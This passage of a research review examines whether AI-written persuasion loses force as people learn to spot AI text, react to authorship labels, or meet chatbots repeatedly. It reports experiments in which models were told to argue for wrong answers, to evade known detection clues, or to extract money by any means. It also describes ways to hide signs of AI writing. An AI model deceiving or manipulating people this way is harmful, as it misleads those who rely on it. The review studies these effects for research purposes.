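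Suspicion may also depend on whether a message is friendly. Dunn (2026), in *U-M study finds people trust AI hostility more than positivity*, reports University of Michigan research in which people were more likely to question the authenticity of positive AI-written messages than of negative ones. This may be because people expect chatbots to be polite and encouraging, so they don't associate insults with them. If so, a campaign could avoid suspicion by asking the model for a harsher tone, and a benchmark of courteous arguments would overstate how alert people are to hostile ones. In the study by Jakesch and colleagues, people associated warm language with human authors. That association may have reversed since then, but the study used online profiles, which are too different from messages for the comparison to show whether it has.

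### Which clues do readers use?

Russell and colleagues asked their skilled readers to explain every verdict. The readers mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, including words that chatbots overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". They mentioned sentence structure in 36%, including the formula "not only ... but also" and lists of exactly three things. They also noticed flawless grammar, a lack of surprises, and quotations in which every expert talks the same way. The other readers distrusted any fancy word or neutral tone, and wrongly expected humans to make fewer grammatical mistakes than AI.

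Specific clues are easy to use but may not last. One reader noticed the names in the articles. Emily or Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of those by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI's later model o1-pro tended to use the names of real people, so a reader who had learned to look for Emily would not have recognised its articles as AI-written.

### The rise and fall of "delve"

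Academic writing provides the best record of how a sign of AI use becomes less useful, because researchers can count words in millions of dated abstracts. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, examined the abstracts of nearly 1.3 million papers posted to the research archive arXiv from 2018 to 2024. "Delve" became much more common after ChatGPT's release and peaked in the first three months of 2024. In March and April, other researchers published lists of words that suggested AI use, including "intricate", "pivotal", "realm" and "showcasing". These words started to become less common in April.

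"Significant" is another word that ChatGPT favours, but its use kept rising. Geng and Trotta suggest that it was too ordinary to arouse suspicion, and that their own paper, which pointed it out, had attracted less attention. "Is" and "are", which ChatGPT uses less than people do, kept declining.

Geng and Trotta believe that "delve" became less common because writers deleted the word or chose different AI outputs. Another group had attributed the decline to GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024, but Geng and Trotta reply that a new model would have caused a later drop. The timing supports their explanation, although a difference of a few weeks in monthly data is weak evidence, and GPT-4o may have prolonged a decline that writers began.

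The cause matters for persuasion tests. If writers removed the word, it might still appear in experiments that show participants the model's unedited text. Readers could then recognise AI more easily in an experiment than in a newspaper, where someone has edited the text. If the model itself had changed, the clue would be gone from both.

The most useful clues to AI authorship are also the easiest to remove. Suppose that a rare word appears in 2% of AI abstracts and 0.1% of human ones. Finding it multiplies the odds of AI authorship by 20, so a reader who thought there was a 5% chance that AI wrote the abstract should now think it's about 51%. A common word that appears in 40% of AI abstracts and 30% of human ones would raise that 5% only to about 7%. But a writer can easily spot and delete the rare word, and once it appears in only 0.1% of AI abstracts too, it is useless as a clue. The common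 word may remain a clue for years because nobody notices it. That helps researchers who count words across thousands of papers, but it's little help to a reader judging a single text.

Combinations of words may last longer as clues than single words. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) found almost no correlation between the use of "underscore" and "delve" in papers from 2022 (0.018), but a clear one in papers from 2024 (0.311). New clues also replace old ones. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) documents the rise of antithesis, the pairing of opposites, in papers on language technology. One of the readers in the study by Russell and colleagues had already complained about a related pattern, "it's not just this, it's this".

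### Hiding the signs and picking them up

A writer can ask a model to remove the signs of AI writing instead of editing the text by hand. Geng and Trotta asked GPT-4o-mini to revise abstracts without using four of the tell-tale words, and the words became rarer but didn't disappear. Russell and colleagues paid their skilled readers to list the clues they relied on, then gave the list to o1-pro and told it to write articles that someone using the list wouldn't recognise as AI-written. The model followed the advice only in part. For example, it used a wider variety of names, but added titles such as "Dr." to them more often than human journalists do.

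Editing also makes it harder to say which texts are AI-written. A person may have a chatbot polish their draft, or put a chatbot's argument in their own words. Desai and colleagues count any human text that has passed through a model as AI prose, even if the model changed only 2% of the words, while the commercial detector Pangram requires more extensive editing. A reader's judgement of a lightly edited text could therefore be right by one definition and wrong by the other. Persuasion tests usually use text written entirely by a model, so they provide little evidence about how people respond to mixed texts.

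Human writing is also changing. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) covers 44 years of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction. Their average word length stayed between 5.0 and 5.4 characters from 1982 to 2020, then moved outside that range in the early 2020s. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) compares the recent change in scientific style with what happens when a language model paraphrases older papers, and attributes the change to the use of such models. These measurements can't distinguish researchers who pasted in AI text from those who picked up its phrasing, but either would make wording a weaker clue to AI authorship. Some of the human articles that the skilled readers wrongly flagged contained "delve" or "crucial". Some writers now try to avoid sounding like AI. *Study finds people are starting to fear sounding like AI* (Hale, 2026) reports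 that professional content creators worry about this.

### How quickly do people learn, and does the skill last?

Feedback can teach people to recognise a particular model's writing within an hour or so. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of passages of about 100 words each, one by a person and the other by GPT-4o. Those who learned the right answer after each pair chose correctly 65.1% of the time, against 55.4% for those who didn't. The odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each pair in the feedback group but did not rise significantly in the other group.

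Feedback also corrected false confidence. Without it, people who were completely sure of their answer were wrong more often than right. People who received feedback relied less on the mistaken assumption that the more readable passage must be human.

Several differences between the studies could explain why feedback helped the Czech participants but not those in the experiments by Jakesch and colleagues. The Czech participants compared two passages side by side and knew that exactly one was AI-written, which is easier than judging a single text. They were also mostly students, and the models and types of text were different. Milička and colleagues used only GPT-4o and tested people in a single session, so we don't know whether the skill would last or work on another model. People rarely get such feedback in everyday life, because they are seldom told which messages were AI-written. How often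 the Czech participants used AI did not predict their accuracy.

Russell and colleagues did test whether skill carries over. Their five skilled readers judged further sets of 60 articles, in which the AI half came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from GPT-4o with an extra round of paraphrasing, or from o1-pro. Averaging the readers' individual scores gives these results:

| Source of the AI articles | AI articles caught | False alarms |
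|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 10% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 95% | 4% |
| o1-pro | 79% | 3% |
| o1-pro, told to avoid the known signs | 74% | 7% |

A majority vote of the five was wrong about only one of the 300 articles, but most people read alone. The drop for o1-pro comes almost entirely from one reader, who had caught 87% of the first GPT-4o articles. The reader treated contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used plenty of both. This reader caught 17% of o1-pro's ordinary articles and none of those written to avoid detection. Another reader, who relied heavily on vocabulary, caught fewer articles when the model was Claude and wrongly flagged 30% of the human ones. The readers who kept their accuracy looked at other features, such as whether the details served a purpose or the quotations sounded natural.

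The skill can therefore survive a change of model, especially if readers don't rely on just a few signs. But o1-pro dates from late 2024, and readers who can recognise its text may not recognise text from the models of late 2026. Those models still leave traces that software can find. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but this doesn't show whether people can learn to see the same traces.

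Readers scored near chance in both 2022 and 2026, but the models improved between those years, so readers may have become better at recognising text from the older ones. Still, only people who regularly write with AI have a proven advantage, and merely using it or receiving its messages seems to teach much less. These regular writers may be overrepresented in persuasion tests. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), two raters suspected AI use in 17.9% of the answers to an online survey of paid participants, the kind many experiments rely on. If the raters were roughly right, the people who take persuasion tests may learn to recognise AI text sooner than the public they represent.

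## Does knowing that a message came from AI weaken it?

Researchers can avoid relying on people to recognize AI-written text by telling them whether a message came from a person or an AI. These experiments measure the discount, the second factor in the formula for how much force AI-written text would lose. Estimates range from zero to more than 40%, and in some experiments people were easier to persuade when they believed they were talking to a machine.

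### A label on a policy message

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed each of 1,601 Americans a message in favour of one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student-athletes. GPT-4o wrote the messages, and the researchers corrected any factual errors. They told one group that the message came from an "expert AI model" and another that a human policy expert had written it. They told the third group nothing about the author. The text for each policy was the same in all three groups.

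Most people believed the label they saw (94.6% for the AI label and 89.3% for the human label). Among people who saw no label, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure.

Support for the policies rose by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Every group read a message, so this is only a before-and-after change, but random assignment makes the comparisons between labels fair.

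| Comparison | Difference in attitude change (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI label against human label | −1.0 | −2.9 to 0.8 |
| AI label against no label | 0.1 | −1.7 to 2.0 |
| AI label against human label, without people who disbelieved their label | −1.8 | −3.7 to 0.1 |

The best estimate is that messages with the AI label changed attitudes about 10% less than messages with the human label. The interval includes both no reduction and a reduction of almost 30%. Gallegos and colleagues planned a sample large enough to detect a 3-point difference 80% of the time, so they could easily have missed a smaller one.

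The comparison between the AI label and no label matters most for lawmakers, since human writing would normally carry no label under most of their proposed rules. The AI label made almost no difference in this comparison. But nearly a third of the unlabelled group already thought an AI had written the message, so the comparison understates the effect of believing an AI wrote it. Leaving out the 86 people who disbelieved their label widens the gap between the AI and human labels almost to statistical significance. However, people who doubt a label may differ from those who accept it, so the remaining groups are no longer strictly comparable.

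Gallegos and colleagues found no sign that experienced AI users reacted worse to the AI label, as they should have if using AI taught people to discount it. However, the sample was too small for a strong test of differences between subgroups. Of five characteristics, only age mattered, with older participants reacting worse to the AI label than to the human one by an estimated 3.1 points.

The design also favoured the AI in two ways. The label described it as an expert, which a plain "AI-generated" tag would not do. The messages also relied on evidence and expert endorsement, which people tend to find credible whoever is writing, as Gallegos and colleagues explained in a 2025 preprint. They expected a larger penalty for AI text that tries to sound human.

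### Lower ratings, unchanged opinions

Other studies have found that people think less of AI-written text. Gallegos and colleagues cite research in which people preferred human-written news, health messages and social media posts because they considered AI less trustworthy or less accurate. They also cite evidence that people's ratings of a political message don't necessarily match how far it moves them. (In their own experiment, the label changed neither.)

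Readers can give a message a low rating and still be persuaded by it, because rating a message is different from forming an opinion on its subject. Suppose a reader learns from an AI-written article that a medicine costs half as much in Canada. She may give the article a low rating because she dislikes the use of AI in journalism, but still remember the price when someone asks her about importing medicines. If she has rarely thought about a subject, an argument from a source she rates as mediocre may be the best one she has heard.

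The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes three studies by Ji and Zhang of messages that corrected false health claims. Readers rated the AI-written corrections higher than the human-written ones for argument and emotional appeal, but lower for source credibility. All three qualities contributed to persuasion. An AI label made the corrections less persuasive, though strong arguments made up for part of the loss.

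Labels seem to have a clearer effect on pictures than on text. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments with social media posts that contained AI-generated images. Labels reduced belief in the posts' main claims by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. A picture of a flooded street is evidence of a flood only if it is a real photograph, so labeling it as AI-generated removes the reason to believe the claim. A label doesn't change whether an argument for importing medicines is sound. Personal stories are probably more like photographs, because a story about caring for a sick child is evidence only if the teller has done so. If so, as the public learns about AI, a benchmark that allows invented personal stories would lose more of its meaning than one limited to arguments and statistics.

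Across a larger body of research, whether the communicator was AI or human made little difference on average. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises a 2023 meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with 53,977 people. AI and human communicators did not differ in their influence on attitudes or behaviour, though AI had less influence on what people said they intended to do. Given the meta-analysis's date, its data come mostly from systems older than today's chatbots.

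### Arguing about conspiracy theories

A conversation gives people more chances to react to the other party than a short message does. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) asked 955 people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed or, if they had none, another belief they held that most experts reject. GPT-4o then argued against it for two rounds. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others that it was an "expert". The researchers also varied whether the model wrote in a human-like tone.

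Participants' confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs. Neither the label nor the tone made a significant difference. The contrast between the labels was weaker than it sounds, because only 45% of the "expert" group clearly described their partner as human afterwards, and 21% suspected an AI. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

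Boissin and colleagues conclude that the facts and evidence persuade people, and a separate experiment on such conversations supports them. In *Just the Facts* (2026), telling the AI to avoid evidence and reasoned counterargument weakened its effect by 7.2 points. Telling it to be brief roughly halved the length of its replies and cut the number of claims by about a third, but did not detectably weaken its effect. The number of claims therefore seems to matter less here than it did in the British policy experiments.

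*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method and got a different answer. Its 554 participants, from Britain and the United States, had negative attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines and described a conspiracy theory about the disease. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, labelled as either an AI or a human, debated the theory with them for three rounds, while a control group chatted about the fire department. Compared with the control group, confidence in the theory fell by 7.9 points under the AI label and 13.8 points under the human label. The effect was therefore about 43% smaller under the AI label.

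To make the human label believable, the researchers invented backstories for a journalist, a communication student and a trainee social worker. They added typing delays and spelling mistakes, and ran the experiment only during office hours. They still had to exclude 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which left about 180 in that group. Ballot and colleagues acknowledge that those who remained may have been unusually trusting.

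By a rough calculation, if the excluded people had changed their minds only as much as the group with the AI label, the gap between the labels would shrink from about 6 points to 4. If they had not changed their minds at all, it would be less than 2 points. The AI label would still make the message less persuasive in both cases, but the true discount could be well below 43%.

Ballot and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference from the earlier study. Health matters more to people personally, so they may pay more attention to who is advising them. People may also have become more cautious about language models since then, after disappointing experiences and bad publicity. Participants did see the labelled AI as less neutral than the supposed human, and those who saw their partner as less neutral changed their minds less.

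Growing caution would be the kind of audience drift that makes a benchmark decay. The two studies can't establish that caution is growing, because they also differ in model, topic, participants and number of rounds. The cover stories alone could explain much of the gap, because a person who believes she is helping to train a young journalist pictures a human being much more clearly than someone talking to an unnamed "expert".

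*Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025) describes a third experiment of this type, in which participants discussed a false political belief with ChatGPT. The researchers told them that their partner was ChatGPT, a human expert or a layperson. The AI reduced confidence in false beliefs under all three labels, and 29% of participants reversed their position. The change was larger when participants believed they were talking to a human expert, but not when they believed they were talking to ChatGPT. This experiment and the one by Ballot and colleagues both show some advantage for a human source, but neither suggests that the AI label makes a chatbot unpersuasive.

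### Why people argue less with a machine

An AI label can also reduce people's resistance to a message. In research by Tormala and Lu, people were more receptive to messages against their own views when they learned that the messages came from AI (Stanford University, 2025). The participants considered AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them than a person.

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) gives a different explanation, based on experiments by Tomaino and Jung. They instructed an AI to change participants' minds and present itself as either a person or an AI. People who thought they were talking to an AI were more easily persuaded. They disagreed with it less openly, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position.

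People argued less with the AI because they thought that it could not be persuaded. Tomaino proposes that people enjoy changing someone's mind, so they see little point in arguing with a partner whose position is fixed. But arguing also helps protect a person's original view. Someone who defends morning exercise has to think of reasons for it, which strengthen her view, and she loses that protection if she simply listens.

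Tomaino and Jung tested this explanation by changing people's reasons for arguing. When they told participants that the AI could be persuaded, the participants argued more and the AI's advantage shrank. The same happened when they gave participants the goal of persuading their partner. The advantage disappeared when participants could not reply to the messages. This would help explain why Gallegos and colleagues found that the label had so little effect, since their participants could only read.

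The explanation doesn't fit every conversation. Ballot and colleagues found that the human label was more persuasive, yet their participants reported arguing back to a similar degree under both labels. However, Tomaino and Jung examined what people wrote, whereas Ballot and colleagues asked people afterwards about the disagreements in their heads. The subject may matter too. People who distrust COVID-19 vaccines have probably argued about them many times, and may have their reasons ready whether or not they type them.

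Learning more about AI could make people harder or easier to persuade. A voter who learns that a campaign has given its chatbot a fixed position may decide that replying is a waste of time, and then absorb its arguments without resistance. Another who has often seen chatbots back down under pressure may enjoy arguing with them. In the disclosure experiment described earlier, participants who knew that the chatbot was there to persuade them argued back more and changed their views about half as much, which suggests that what people learn about a chatbot's purpose is important.

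### Teaching people how language models work

LLMimic, the role-playing tutorial tested in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tries to teach people to resist AI persuasion by explaining how the technology works. Participants play a model in training. They first predict the next word in a text, then imitate example answers, and finally choose the answers that a scoring system prefers. The tutorial also shows how models persuade, for instance with emotional appeals and details about the user. A control group watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI.

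The trial took place in December 2025 with 274 people in the United States. After the tutorial or the video, each person talked with one of three chatbots. The first asked for a donation to Save the Children. The second, MakeMePay, tried to get money by any means, for no particular cause. The third helped people book a hotel and promoted certain hotels as "Featured". The researchers counted an attempt as successful if the person paid anything or chose a promoted hotel.

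The LLMimic tutorial raised self-reported AI literacy from 51.4 to 55.2, on a ten-question scale with a maximum of 70. It also affected behaviour, cutting a chatbot's odds of success by 42%. If half of the control group had given in, about 37% of the trained group would have.

That estimate is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 4% to a 65% reduction in the odds, and the p-value was 0.045, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Success rates were lower in all three tasks, but each task had only about 90 participants, so the evidence comes from the tasks combined. The persuasion attempt followed soon after the lesson, so the trial doesn't show whether the effect lasts.

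Lower trust in AI does not seem to explain the result. On a seven-point scale, trust fell from 5.13 to 4.70 after the tutorial, but it fell almost as much after the video, from 4.91 to 4.54. Ratings again diverged from persuasion in the hotel task, where people who had done the tutorial chose the promoted hotel less often than the control group but rated the chatbot as more ethical.

Among people who agreed to pay, those who took the tutorial gave more to the charity ($71.81 on average, against $62.54) and less to MakeMePay ($43.18, against $60.82). These averages don't establish that the tutorial improved judgement, because they leave out everyone who refused, and the tutorial may have changed who refused. It may have reduced the number of people who gave to the charity while making the remaining donors more generous.

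Ordinary experience with AI did not protect participants the way the lesson did. How much they had used AI before the trial had almost no relation to whether a chatbot persuaded them, and those who trusted AI more at the start were not significantly easier to persuade.

### What if trust in AI falls?

Goel argues that AI messages could lose force if public trust declines, either in general or within particular groups, as has happened to experts in polarised debates. Ballot and colleagues similarly suggest that growing caution could weaken these messages. Boissin and colleagues hold that people respond to good evidence whoever presents it, which implies that AI would stay persuasive as long as its evidence is good.

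The label experiments don't settle this disagreement. Two labels may produce the same change of mind because people find the two sources equally believable. In 2024, an "expert AI" may have been about as credible as a policy expert. The effect of content also depends partly on trust, because someone who reads 30 factual claims in a quarter of an hour can't check them all and has to take most of them on the chatbot's word. In an interview reported by Dolan (2025) in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, Boissin said that the label didn't matter in her experiment, but that this doesn't mean the source never matters. Her team plans to test an AI that people have reason to distrust.

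DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. Between December 2025 and January 2026, 2,144 Americans talked to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 about a belief that most economists reject, such as the benefits of rent control. Some first read that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed towards the party they opposed. The stronger version of this warning added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

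Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 after the milder warning and by 0.86 after the stronger one, so the stronger warning reduced the change by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). Among people who had strongly held the mistaken belief, 34.4% completely reversed their view without a warning, compared with 22.1% after the stronger warning.

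The true loss of persuasion may be somewhat larger, because some participants would have given a milder answer the second time anyway. If that accounted for 0.20 of the 1.20 points, the stronger warning would have removed 0.34 points of the remaining 1.00, or 34%.

After the stronger warning, people wrote more and argued more, which fits Tomaino's account of how arguing protects an opinion. The warning lowered general trust in chatbots by only 0.10 standard deviations, while its effect on the belief under discussion was about twice as large. The suspicion that this chatbot was on the other side seems to have mattered more than any general doubt about AI.

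This experiment supports Goel's view that lower trust would weaken AI persuasion, but it also shows that most of the effect can remain after a warning that directly attacks the chatbot's neutrality. If the whole public reacted to the stronger warning as these participants did, a model that scored 12 points on a persuasion benchmark would score about 8.6. That drop would be large for a safety threshold, but the model would still be more persuasive than the elite debaters in the 2026 study.

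Trust in AI may also divide along party lines rather than fall among everyone. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that most people who had received no warning did not yet have strong opinions about language models' political leanings. They expect this to change because politicians increasingly accuse AI of bias. President Trump has called it "woke", while prominent Democrats worry that it reproduces prejudices in human writing. If each party came to distrust different models, a benchmark's result would depend on which model the researchers used and how many supporters of each party they recruited.

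### What one label can't show about years of experience

People's reactions to an AI label may depend on their past experience with chatbots. They may remember a chatbot inventing a court case or giving good medical advice, and they may have friends with strong opinions about chatbots. Gallegos and colleagues collected responses over two days in July 2024, and they say that researchers should repeat the experiment as people become more familiar with AI. Comparing heavy and light users in a single month is a poor substitute for repeating the experiment later, because people who already trust chatbots probably use them more often.

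A repeated label experiment could still miss a change in the audience. It measures the difference between people who are told that AI wrote a message and people who aren't. If everyone comes to assume that unlabelled text is AI-written, both groups will give the message less weight and the label will make no difference. In the earlier example, with a discount of one half, 30% of readers recognised the text as AI-written and the average effect was 8.5 points instead of 10. Labelled readers, who all know that AI wrote it, would move by 5 points, so the label would appear to reduce the effect by 3.5 points. If 95% of unlabelled readers believed that AI wrote it, they would move by 5.25 points, and the label would appear to reduce the effect by only a quarter of a point, even with the same discount. The gap would also shrink if people stopped minding AI authorship. To tell these cases apart,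 researchers would have to ask the unlabelled group who they think wrote the message, and compare the size of the persuasive effect from one year to the next.

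## Does AI persuasion weaken when the same people meet it again?

Long-term changes in AI persuasion will take years to measure, but researchers can already study how the same people respond to a chatbot over several meetings. The clearest decline appeared in a half-hour quiz, in which two AI models lost most or all of their lead over human persuaders by the tenth question. In studies lasting days or weeks, people's views of the chatbot mostly stayed the same or became more favorable, but few of those studies had the chatbot argue for a fixed position.

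### A quiz with a persuasive partner

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 Americans for an online quiz and randomly assigned 354 to be persuaders and 888 to be quiz takers. Of the quiz takers, 354 chatted with a human persuader, 354 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 180 worked alone.

The quiz had ten questions, each with two answers. Some were trivia, such as whether Darwin sailed on the *Beagle*. Some paired a real answer with an invented one, such as Port Vila or Port Alba as the capital of Vanuatu. Others asked for a prediction, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks. For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer (truthful persuasion) or the wrong one (deceptive persuasion). For predictions, the recent trend counted as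 the right answer. The quiz taker and persuader then chatted for two to three minutes. Quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI and that its advice might not help. They did not see the correct answers until the end.

Everyone received £5, and the 50 most successful persuaders and the 75 most accurate quiz takers each earned a £10 bonus.

Liu and colleagues measured compliance, the share of answers that matched the one the persuader argued for. The study assigned each persuader a side at random, so people who ignored the persuader would still comply about half the time. Compliance was 59.9% with human persuaders and 67.5% with Claude. Claude's lead was smaller when it argued for right answers (88.6% against 85.1%) than when it argued for wrong ones (45.7% against 35.4%). People who worked alone got 70.2% of the questions right, while those Claude tried to mislead got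 55.1% right.

A follow-up experiment with 559 people used DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, and replaced the predictions with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. It had no human persuaders, so the researchers compared DeepSeek with the humans from the earlier experiment on the question types that both had used. DeepSeek led by about 3 points overall, which could be due to chance, but it misled people significantly more often than the humans had.

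Both models' leads over the human persuaders shrank during the quiz, which these averages don't show. Claude began about 13 points ahead and lost about 1 point with each further question, so its lead was about 4 points by the tenth and last question. DeepSeek began about 7 points ahead and lost about 0.8 per question, which left it level with the humans. The human persuaders did no worse at the end than at the start.

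The decline looks larger when compared with the 50% compliance expected from people who ignore their partner. Claude's average of 67.5% and its loss of 1 point per question imply that compliance fell from about 72% on the first question to 63% on the last. Its margin above 50% therefore fell from about 22 points to 13, a loss of about two-fifths in half an hour. A benchmark that gave each person one question would therefore rate the same model as more persuasive than one that gave similar people ten questions each.

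### Did people distrust the AI or tire of its style?

Liu and colleagues looked for the cause by separating truthful from deceptive persuasion. They also compared compliance before and after a quiz taker had detected a deception. They counted a deception as detected when the quiz taker stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while the persuader argued for the wrong one.

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek v3 | Humans |
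|---|---|---|---|
| Change per question when arguing for the right answer (points) | −0.45 | −0.43 | +0.24 |
| Change per question when arguing for the wrong answer (points) | −1.58 | −1.29 | −0.03 |
| Compliance before and after being caught out | 72.6% → 60.5% | 67.0% → 57.4% | 60.0% → 59.1% |

Only the declines for wrong answers were statistically significant. Claude's decline of 1.58 points per question adds up to about 14 points over the quiz. The smaller decline for right answers may still be real, and would add up to about 4 points.

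This pattern suggests that people learned their partner was unreliable. In one exchange, Claude told a quiz taker that Darwin had sailed on the *Endeavour* and that the *Beagle* was Captain Cook's ship. Anyone who recognized these errors had good reason to doubt Claude's later claims.

Well-informed people are more likely to catch a persuader out, and they would also comply less on later questions because they know more answers. But this should apply equally to people with human partners, whose compliance hardly changed after they caught a persuader out. Tiredness should also have affected both groups.

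Human persuaders' influence may have held steady partly because it was smaller to begin with. When they argued for wrong answers, they lowered accuracy by 7.8 points, compared with 15.1 for Claude. Claude's confident tone may also matter. It used words like "absolutely" and "completely" more often than the humans did, and compliance was higher when persuaders used such words. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which confident people seemed more credible until others learned they were wrong, after which their confidence could make them less credible.

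The other explanation is that people grew tired of the AI's style, or came to see it as a tactic. Liu and colleagues used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to count repeated rhetorical patterns in each conversation. The average was 5.3 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5.7 for DeepSeek and 3.1 for the humans. The persuasion knowledge model would predict that people show some resistance to patterns they recognise as attempts to persuade them.

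The evidence for this is weaker. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the humans about 14, so it had more room for patterns of any kind. It reused individual words only slightly more than the humans did, and the humans' reuse grew faster during the quiz. Claude presumably wrote in much the same style whether it was defending a right or wrong answer, so boredom with that style should have weakened truthful persuasion about as much as deceptive persuasion.

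Believing that their partner was an AI does not seem to have caused the decline by itself. After the quiz, 91% of people who had talked to Claude said their partner was an AI, but so did 51% of those who had talked to a human. Among people with human partners, those who wrongly thought they had talked to an AI complied about as much as those who guessed correctly, and neither group became significantly harder to mislead as the quiz went on. The groups were small, so this is only tentative evidence that people were reacting to how their partner behaved rather than to AI in general.

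Liu and colleagues did not plan the analysis of question order in advance, so the decline they found could be accidental. That is less likely because both models showed the same decline in separate experiments.

### Finding out that the AI was wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) directly tested whether people stop listening to an unreliable AI. Some participants were told after each round whether the model had argued for the truth. Those who learned that it had been wrong four times in a row relied on it less. Without such feedback, a model that had been wrong in the last four rounds persuaded people as often as one that had been right.

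Even with feedback, most people kept listening to a consistently unhelpful model to some extent. Reliance on it fell to a level indistinguishable from chance (21%) only among people who had been very confident of their own answer beforehand. People also adjusted less to the reliability of human advisers than to that of AI, which fits the steady results of the human persuaders in the quiz. Greater trust in humans doesn't explain this difference, because a helpful human persuaded people less often than an AI that was right only some of the time.

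The quiz takers in the experiments by Liu and colleagues received no feedback either, but many of their questions were easy. On 12 of the 54 questions in the Claude experiment, more than 90% of people working alone chose the right answer, so quiz takers could often tell when an argument was wrong. People have fewer chances to catch errors in political conversations, and participants in the 2026 experiments on British policy could barely tell when the chatbot was making things up. A chatbot could therefore mislead people about an unfamiliar policy for a long time without losing their trust.

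### Contact over days and weeks

To show that a chatbot's influence declines over a longer period, researchers would need to have it try to persuade the same people repeatedly and compare them with a control group each time. Researchers designed most of the longer studies to answer other questions.

In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. People became slightly more willing to take its advice with each session. They also felt closer to it and thought it more competent and useful.

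Some participants used versions of the chatbot that could draw on a personal survey or on summaries of earlier conversations. After the first day, they were less willing to take its advice than people with the ordinary version. The gap then narrowed, especially for the version that used the survey. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people are put off at first when an unfamiliar chatbot seems to know too much about them, but then get used to it. If so, repeated contact can reduce resistance as well as build it.

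However, accepting advice is different from being persuaded. These participants had come for help, and the chatbot was not arguing for a set position. The analysis also leaves out the roughly one in ten participants who started but did not finish, so it may miss some of the people who had grown tired of the chatbot.

An older study, *Persuasion at First Sight?* (Ischen, Araujo and colleagues, 2024), did include a sales message. For three weeks, 242 people in the Netherlands used a scripted assistant that suggested recipes every weekday. On three of those days it also recommended a brand of lemonade. Opinions of the brand rose from 4.55 to 4.91 on a seven-point scale, while trust in the assistant barely changed. There was no comparison group without the lemonade recommendations, so opinions may have risen because the brand became more familiar. Three recommendations over three weeks are also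 much milder persuasion than ten arguments in half an hour.

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) came closer to repeated argument. In this Italian project, each of 770 adults had four conversations, a week apart, with the same model on the same topic (climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation). After each conversation, participants rated how strongly they still held their original view and how far the conversation had changed their mind. They also said how they would split an imaginary €100 between themselves and a charity.

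*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) reports that most people's answers stayed close to where they had started, with a typical rating moving about 10 points out of 100 from one week to the next. People with strong convictions rarely lost them, although many said the conversations had influenced them somewhat. Those who trusted AI more tended to report more influence.

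This stability is weak evidence of whether the AI's influence declined. The researchers told the models to point out fallacies in people's arguments, not to win them over to a particular position. Everyone talked to an AI, so there was no control group. People also gave their ratings only after each conversation, so the study couldn't measure the effect of the first one. Someone whose conviction stayed at 80 for four weeks could have been unmoved by the AI throughout, or could have changed her mind before the first rating. Of the 2,644 people who registered, only 29% reached the final sample, and those who lost patience with the chatbot were probably among the first to leave.

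*Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026) came closest to the right design, because it measured persuasion against a control group twice, about two months apart. Participants chose between products with more or less packaging before and after a conversation about sustainability. Some talked to a speaking avatar, such as a beluga whale or a likeness of Greta Thunberg, and others to a text chatbot. In the first session, the avatars increased the number of greener choices by 0.4 to 0.6 out of four, compared with no conversation. Of the 576 participants, 287 returned for the second session, some of whom had also had a conversation in between. At the start of that session, the beluga group made about 0.7 more green choices than the control group, which was the only significant difference. The conversations that followed produced no significant further gain over the control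 group for any avatar.

Many people had little room left to improve, which could explain the lack of a further gain without any loss of influence. Half of the beluga group already chose all four greener products before the later session began. Each group had only about 50 people, too few to detect a modest effect reliably. The text chatbot had no effect on product choices in the first session, so the study can't show whether written persuasion weakens with repetition.

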